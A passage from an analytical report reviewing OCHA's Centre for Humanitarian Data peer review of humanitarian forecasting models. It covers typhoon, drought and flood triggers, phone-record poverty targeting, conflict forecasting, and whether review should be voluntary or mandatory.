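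OCHA's *Anticipatory Action Framework Philippines* (2025) contains the closest match to the review's main recommendation. The 510 model still provides a trigger at least 72 hours before landfall, now with separate thresholds for each region. If that trigger fails, agencies can use a second one if the state weather bureau reports a super typhoon with sustained winds of at least 185 km/h at any time up to landfall. The second trigger gives much less lead time, so the plan also includes aid for the first weeks after the storm. OCHA links the new trigger to lessons from the 2024 typhoon season, and it's unclear how much the peer review contributed.

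On 6 November 2025, CERF released nearly $6 million ahead of Typhoon Fung-wong, which made landfall three days later. The OCHA update in ReliefWeb's *Typhoon Fung-Wong* (2025) attributes the release to the new wind-speed trigger, after forecasters predicted winds of 195 km/h. The World Food Programme's *Anticipatory Action to mitigate the impacts of Super Typhoon Uwan* (2025) attributes it to the 510 model instead. OCHA's account is probably more reliable on the CERF release, since OCHA manages the fund. The World Food Programme used $3.1 million from Germany to send cash to 210,000 people in two regions outside the CERF plan.

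Other agencies have had mixed experience with the model. A network of aid organisations used it for Tropical Storm Trami in October 2024. Start Network's *Start Ready* (2025) reports that it triggered 42 hours before landfall and again afterwards, as the storm affected more municipalities. Payments of £662,600 reached 37,399 people. The Philippine Red Cross, the model's first user, now has a wind-speed trigger, according to Anticipation Hub's *The Philippine Red Cross acts to protect people*. That trigger worked for Fung-wong but not for Typhoon Kalmaegi a week earlier. Kalmaegi killed 213 people and Fung-wong 33, according to the United Nations, so a wind threshold can also miss a deadly storm.

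### The drought trigger in Burkina Faso

The Centre itself built the drought trigger for Burkina Faso, which uses only the IRI's seasonal rainfall forecast. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Model Report* (2022) on this trigger is nevertheless the most critical of the three. The technical reviewer, from the Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre, found the model simple and ready for a pilot, but also wanted a second forecast to check it against, a reason for requiring dry conditions over at least 10% of the area, and an explanation of how such a coarse forecast could guide aid to particular places.

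The ethical reviewer went beyond the forecast and questioned the scheme as a whole:

- **Choice of regions.** The plan covered four regions, including Boucle du Mouhoun. It left out Est, which was at high risk on several counts, including hunger, and did not explain why.
- **Conflict.** Fighting, food prices and broken supply chains also cause hunger in Burkina Faso, but only rainfall could release the money. Both reviewers wanted more attention to the risks of handing out aid in a conflict.
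- **Use of the money.** The country's humanitarian response plan was severely short of funds. The reviewer asked what else $15 million could achieve, in the region or globally, and whether the pilot would take money from more urgent needs.
- **Human control.** The scheme had no way for a person to stop a release, although an evaluation of OCHA's work in Ethiopia had recommended one.

Agencies agree on automatic triggers so that nobody can delay the money once the threshold is reached. A stop mechanism brings back some of the risk of delay, but without one, aid could go ahead after fighting had made it dangerous to distribute. The reviewer recommended only that OCHA look into a stop mechanism.

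The reviewer also found no analysis of the scheme's risks, harms and benefits. In its 2019 template, the Centre had told reviewers to ask for one before starting on the matrix, so its staff could have noticed the omission without outside help.

### The drought trigger in Niger

OCHA's trigger for Niger has a predictive part, which uses seasonal rainfall forecasts, and an observational part, which uses the Standardized Precipitation Index. The index compares measured rainfall with what is normal for the place and time of year.

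Mohammad Shamsudduha of University College London did the technical review. According to the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Model Report* (2023), the forecasts correlated only weakly with observed rainfall around Maradi and Niamey. In the north, the correlation was low or negative; a negative correlation means the forecast tended to be wetter where or when less rain fell. Shamsudduha suggested tailoring the model to separate areas and checking the forecasts against the observational part, which he considered a strength.

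The findings on resolution contradict each other. The forecast grid has cells of 0.05 degrees, or about 5.5 km from north to south. In one bullet point this resolution is "appropriate for a national-scale model", and in the next it is too high for a model that depends mainly on rainfall. The second judgement is more convincing. Seasonal forecasts are usually much coarser, and dividing them into small cells doesn't by itself add local information. Shamsudduha also noted that the Centre had not explained in detail how it did this. OCHA could not follow both judgements, so the moderator should have resolved the conflict before publication.

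The ethical reviewer, Andrea Romaoli Garcia, considered false positives more tolerable than false negatives. OCHA had chosen "no-regrets" aid, which is useful even if no drought follows, whereas a missed drought leaves people without timely help. The reviewer in Burkina Faso was less willing to accept this reasoning, because money spent in a normal year is no longer available for other needs. The two positions fit into one comparison. Releasing the money is worthwhile if

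p × B₁ + (1 − p) × B₀ > A

Here p is the probability of drought, B₁ is the benefit of the aid if drought comes, B₀ is its benefit if the rains are normal, and A is the benefit of spending the same money elsewhere. No-regrets aid raises B₀, so a less certain forecast is enough to justify acting. When other urgent programmes lack funds, A is higher and the forecast has to be more certain. The aid is free of regret only if B₀ is at least as large as A. Neither review included estimates of these values.

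CERF released $9.5 million in Niger while this review was still under way. OCHA's *Niger* (2024) dates the release to August 2022, after the south-west had its driest June and July in 30 years. The plan was to help 160,000 people, partly through paid work on firebreaks that protect grazing land. Measured rainfall triggered the release, so the weak seasonal forecasts did not affect it. However, the Implementation Plan that the ethical reviewer assessed dates from October, two months after the release.

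### A gate or advice after the fact

None of the three reviews served as a gate.

| Scheme | When it began | Review | What happened before the review ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | Endorsed in September 2021 | September 2021 to July 2022 | The trigger missed Typhoon Rai in December 2021 |
| Burkina Faso | 2021 framework | May to December 2022 | No release recorded in the review |
| Niger | Selected as a pilot in 2021 | May 2022 to January 2023 | CERF released $9.5 million in August 2022 |

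Before OCHA adopted the typhoon model, a study had compared three models, and the Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre had judged the chosen approach suitable for CERF. These checks helped OCHA pick a model, but OCHA still started without a plan for rapid intensification. The peer review was advice for later seasons, and 510's lead developer, Aklilu Teklesadik, described it as a valuable source of improvements for 2022.

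There is a reasonable case for not making schemes wait for a review to finish. The 2019 draft estimated that a review would take one to two months, but these reviews took seven to ten. If OCHA had held back the money in Niger until the review ended, 160,000 people would have gone without early help because of doubts about a forecast that played no part in releasing the money.

The order of the steps also makes an early ethical review difficult, because agencies have usually agreed on the regions, the budget and the kind of aid by the time a definite plan exists. By the time a reviewer asks why Est was left out, for example, that decision is hard to change. Participants in Partnership on AI's workshops wanted an earlier review stage, so that reviewers could help clients with ethical questions while the model was still being developed. A reviewer could start the list of stakeholders and failures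 from a draft plan with a few possible actions, and the full matrix could follow once the agencies had settled the details.

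## The published reviews and the limits of a voluntary process

The Centre has published results for 12 models, including Foresight, whose review stopped after two steps. The 12 do not include OCHA-Bucky, for which only the Model Card was published.

| Posted | Model | Developer | What it estimates | Steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | Foresight | Danish Refugee Council, with IBM | Displacement one to three years ahead | First two |
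| Undated | Malawi mobility model | Cooper/Smith | Movement of people within Malawi | Final report |
| March 2022 | Cider | Global Policy Lab, University of California, Berkeley | Poverty, from phone records | Final report |
| 2022 | Typhoon impact model | 510 | Houses that a typhoon will severely damage | All five |
| February 2023 | Burkina Faso drought trigger | The Centre | Chance of below-average rain | All five |
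| February 2023 | Niger drought trigger | OCHA | Drought risk | All five |
| July 2023 | Bangladesh flood trigger | Built for an OCHA scheme | Floods | Final report |
| July 2023 | INFORM Risk Index | INFORM partnership | Each country's risk of crises and disasters | Final report |
| July 2023 | Nepal flood trigger | Built for an OCHA scheme | Floods | Final report |
| July 2023 | Chad drought trigger | Built for an OCHA scheme | Drought | Final report |
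| July 2023 | Global Displacement Monitoring | Not named in the Centre's notice | Displacement worldwide | Final report |
| September 2024 | Conflict Alert System (CAST) | ACLED | Violent events over the next 24 weeks | Final report |

For the models marked "final report", the Centre issued a Model Report, which normally follows both the technical and the ethical review.

The Centre for Humanitarian Data posted five peer review reports between 11 and 18 July 2023, but only one in the next 14 months, a review of CAST that it dates to 26 September 2024. AmeriGEOSS's September 2025 copy of the Centre's file list includes no later review, and there is no sign of one from 2026.

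Half of the 12 models serve OCHA's own anticipatory action schemes. Most of the others are general tools that many organisations can use for different purposes. These are harder to review for ethics because no single Implementation Plan covers all their uses.

### Phone records in Malawi and in Cider

Two of the models use mobile-phone records, which, unlike rainfall data, can put individuals at risk. The data firm Cooper/Smith began working in Malawi in 2018 to help decide where new health facilities should go, and turned to COVID-19 in 2020. It used anonymised, aggregated records, with authorisation from the communications regulator and approval from a research review board. Such records can show how many people travel between two districts without naming them, although a very small group may still be recognisable.

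Cider needs more detail about each person. It is a free toolkit that estimates the poverty of individuals and households to help agencies decide who should get aid. An agency first surveys a sample of people about their income or spending. It then matches the answers to those people's phone records, trains a model on the result and applies the model to other subscribers. Cider can compute around 2,000 measures from these records. The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Cider* (2023) lists the World Food Programme and the World Bank as users.

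A false negative here is a poor household that gets no help. In Global Policy Lab's *Recommendations*, Cider's developers advise users to compare it with the available alternatives, such as selecting people by where they live, and always with random selection. To detect bias, they advise checking whether the model systematically overestimates or underestimates a group's poverty, and whether it selects too many or too few people from the group. The second check needs care because, if one group really is poorer, selecting the same share of every group would leave many of that group's poorest members without aid.

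The developers also recommend an outside audit, partly because an organisation that audits itself has a conflict of interest. The Centre's March 2022 review can't fill that role for every aid programme. An expert can examine the toolkit's code and bias checks, but each agency that uses it makes its own decisions about consent, storage and who may see the records. The ethical reviewer of Niger's drought trigger, by contrast, could deal with privacy briefly because the trigger used no personal data. The Centre reported little concern about re-identification and recommended a new assessment if the trigger began to use such data.

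### Floods, country risk and conflict

The flood reviews, like those of the typhoon and drought schemes, came late. The Centre posted the reviews for Bangladesh and Nepal in the second week of July 2023, after the monsoon had begun. By then, agencies in Nepal had reached over 71,000 people after a release of funds, according to a preliminary count in the Centre's *Triggering Anticipatory Action for Floods in Nepal* (2023). Unless staff had acted on earlier drafts, most changes would have had to wait for the next season.

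The INFORM Risk Index differs in rating countries' general risk rather than forecasting a particular event. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2024) audited it separately the following year. The audited version combined 74 indicators for 191 countries. The auditors concluded that the index adequately represented most of the underlying data, and suggested improvements. The JRC leads INFORM's technical work, so this audit came from inside the partnership. The Centre's review was therefore a useful second check, although OCHA is an INFORM partner too.

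ACLED, an organisation that records political violence around the world, built CAST to forecast the number of violent events in each of the next six four-week periods. According to ACLED's *CAST methodology*, the forecasts cover battles, explosions and other remote violence, and violence against civilians, for every country and its provinces. Like Foresight, CAST uses gradient-boosted trees. Many of its inputs come from ACLED's records of recent violence, and others describe population, infant mortality and political institutions.

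Separate forecasts for a country's provinces may not add up to the forecast for the whole country, so ACLED adjusts all of them just enough to make them agree. It simulates how the model would have performed in the past and uses the size of the errors to put a range around each forecast. It also publishes the accuracy of earlier forecasts beside the new ones. A technical reviewer would therefore have much more information to assess than Foresight's reviewers did.

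The Centre's reviewers may have assessed an earlier version of ACLED's model. ACLED now issues forecasts every week, but its glossary still refers to months, which suggests that the method has changed. A Model Card describes one version of a model, and the framework does not seem to require another review after a major change.

A count of events is also a poor guide to how many people will need aid. ACLED has no minimum death toll for a battle, so a skirmish counts the same as an assault that drives thousands of people from their homes. ACLED's *The Raleigh Report* (2025) treats CAST as short-term warning but criticises forecasts one to 30 years ahead, urging analysts to "stop pretending we accurately predict conflict". Foresight's displacement forecasts fall partly in that range and depend partly on conflict, so the criticism also applies to them.

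### What the Partnership on AI's pilot found

The fullest account of how participants experience the peer review process comes from a pilot that Partnership on AI ran with the Centre. The pilot consisted of four online workshops, a weekly diary and three short surveys. In the workshops, the Centre's staff mapped what reviewers, moderators and clients go through at each stage.

Much of what the pilot found about clients and reviewers is therefore the staff's informed guess. The finding that reviewers could not see what effect their work had is better supported, because reviewers had said so in surveys. They may never learn whether a client changed anything, which can make volunteers harder to keep.

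Relying on volunteers also slows the process. Moderators found it hard to hold them to a timetable and to coordinate them with clients. This probably helps explain why the typhoon and drought reviews took so long.

The Model Card was another problem because clients could find it long and tedious to fill in, and reviewers used to academic papers could find its format difficult. The Centre also wanted partners without technical training to understand it, but one staff member worried that they "may get lost in long technical documentation". It is hard for one form to suit all three groups, and a short summary with a technical annex would probably work better.

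Some clients may want the review as an endorsement that will help them raise money, which gives them a reason to leave out bad news. The moderator can do little if they refuse to share it.

Three staff members answered the survey before the pilot, and four answered the one midway through. All of them thought their documentation helped colleagues take over work, improved collaboration and increased users' trust. Only about half of the four thought it helped them consider fairness and bias issues they had not thought about before. With so few respondents, one changed answer would move a result by at least 25 percentage points. They were also rating their own team's work, so the surveys can't show whether reviews made any model better.

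Ideas from the workshops included a one-page introduction for clients, a public archive of reviews and a lighter process. At the end, participants said they still had to put what they had learned into practice. One wanted to work out how to influence the wider system before developing the review further.

### Independence when OCHA is the client

When OCHA submits a trigger for review, it also runs the review. In Niger, it wrote the Model Card and the Implementation Plan, and its Centre ran the review and published the result. The Centre had also recommended the typhoon model before moderating that model's review. There was a connection even in Malawi, where Digital Impact Alliance (2021) and Cooper/Smith thank OCHA, among others, for data and technical support in their report, though that may refer partly to the review itself.

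Outside reviewers reduce this problem, but some also have links to the system they are judging. The ethical reviewer for Niger had a role with the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The Centre described the ethical reviewer for Burkina Faso as an expert from DFID, Britain's aid department, although the government had abolished DFID two years earlier. Britain is a major donor to CERF. A donor has good reason to ask whether the fund spends its money well, as this reviewer did, but its interests differ from those of people in Burkina Faso. The reviewer noted that the plan said little about affected communities, and the review process also gives them no formal role.

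The Burkina Faso report is the best evidence that the Centre doesn't suppress criticism of its own work. But the Centre never published results for OCHA-Bucky, another of its own models. Since clients decide on publication, the published reports may be more favorable than the unpublished ones. The Centre does not seem to publish a count of the models submitted, so outsiders can't check for this bias.

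Two changes would help and take little effort. For OCHA's own triggers, a university or another agency could choose the reviewers and moderate the review. The Centre could also list every review when it starts and show its current stage, so that readers could see which reviews are unfinished.

### Voluntary review or a duty

The main argument for a voluntary process is that it encourages organisations to submit their models. A client that controls publication has less to fear from an honest description of its model's faults. An early project can get free advice without risking its reputation, and a small organisation does not have to pay for an audit. The Centre also has no authority over the Danish Refugee Council or ACLED. It has published only about three reviews a year, and it would quickly run out of volunteers if every humanitarian model had to be reviewed.

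The organisations with the weakest models have the least reason to volunteer for review, and the people who bear the consequences of a wrong forecast usually have no say in whether anyone checks it. Participants in the Partnership on AI's workshops suggested telling clients that using models without review was irresponsible, and pointed out that academics don't accept unreviewed results.

Canada's federal government requires expert review of some of its own systems. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making sorts systems that make or support administrative decisions into four levels of impact. From the second level up, a department must have at least one qualified expert review the system, and must publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system goes into use.

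The comparison fits Cider best, because a programme that uses it decides whether particular people get a benefit, whereas a drought trigger releases money for whole regions. The Canadian government can also give orders to its departments, while no body has equivalent authority over the aid sector.

OCHA manages CERF and could make a published review a condition for approving a new trigger. The Centre for Humanitarian Data works on a limited number of schemes that use such triggers, so reviewing them would be a much smaller task than reviewing the whole sector. If the review took place before OCHA endorsed a scheme, it would not delay funding once a drought or flood was on its way. In an emergency, OCHA could approve a scheme for one season and publish the review before the next. Other organisations could keep the voluntary process.

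OCHA would still be free to ignore the advice. It would help if OCHA also published a short reply to each recommendation, like the answers 510 gave its technical reviewer. OCHA would then have to explain, for example, why it had decided against a way to stop a release in Burkina Faso.

### The framework in 2026

In a conference abstract, Poirier, of the Centre, says the reviews increase transparency and accountability, and offers the framework as a starting point for discussing gaps in good practice. In June 2026, the Centre's data science page still invited organisations to submit models and experts to apply as technical or ethical reviewers. But no new report has appeared since September 2024, so the invitation is weak evidence that reviews are still taking place.

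OCHA has had much less money since then. In April 2025, its head, Tom Fletcher, told staff that it had a funding gap of almost $60 million and planned to cut 20% of posts, according to Jamaica Observer's *UN to cut humanitarian operations staff by 20%* (2025). Gichuki's *UN humanitarian arm faces major layoffs amid US$60 million budget shortfall* reports that this meant about 500 people, and cites an internal email about plans to close OCHA's office in The Hague, where the Centre was based.

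The Centre is still operating after the cuts, and it published *The State of Open Humanitarian Data 2026* in March 2026. It's unclear how many people still work on peer review, or whether the cuts affected that work directly. The cuts can't fully explain the lack of new reports, because the pace had already dropped after July 2023.

Aid workers have taken up a kind of AI that the framework was not designed for. Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026) describes a January 2026 survey, with 1,729 responses from more than 120 countries, which found that individuals' use of commercial tools was driving much of the uptake. The Academy's *An introduction to human in the loop* (2026) reports that 75% of practitioners used AI tools regularly for work in 2026, but fewer than a quarter of organisations had a formal AI policy.

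The Centre for Humanitarian Data (2024) published a briefing note in April 2024 that covered generative models, which produce text or images. It does not seem to have extended the peer review to them, and none of the 12 published reviews concerns one. Parts of the process would still apply, such as the Ethical Matrix and the questions about intended use. The questions about lead time and missed crises would not suit a chatbot that summarises reports or answers questions from people seeking aid. Reviewers would need to test whether the chatbot invents facts, leaks personal data or gives different answers in different languages. An aid agency that buys a commercial chatbot also can't describe the training data in detail, because it didn't build the model.
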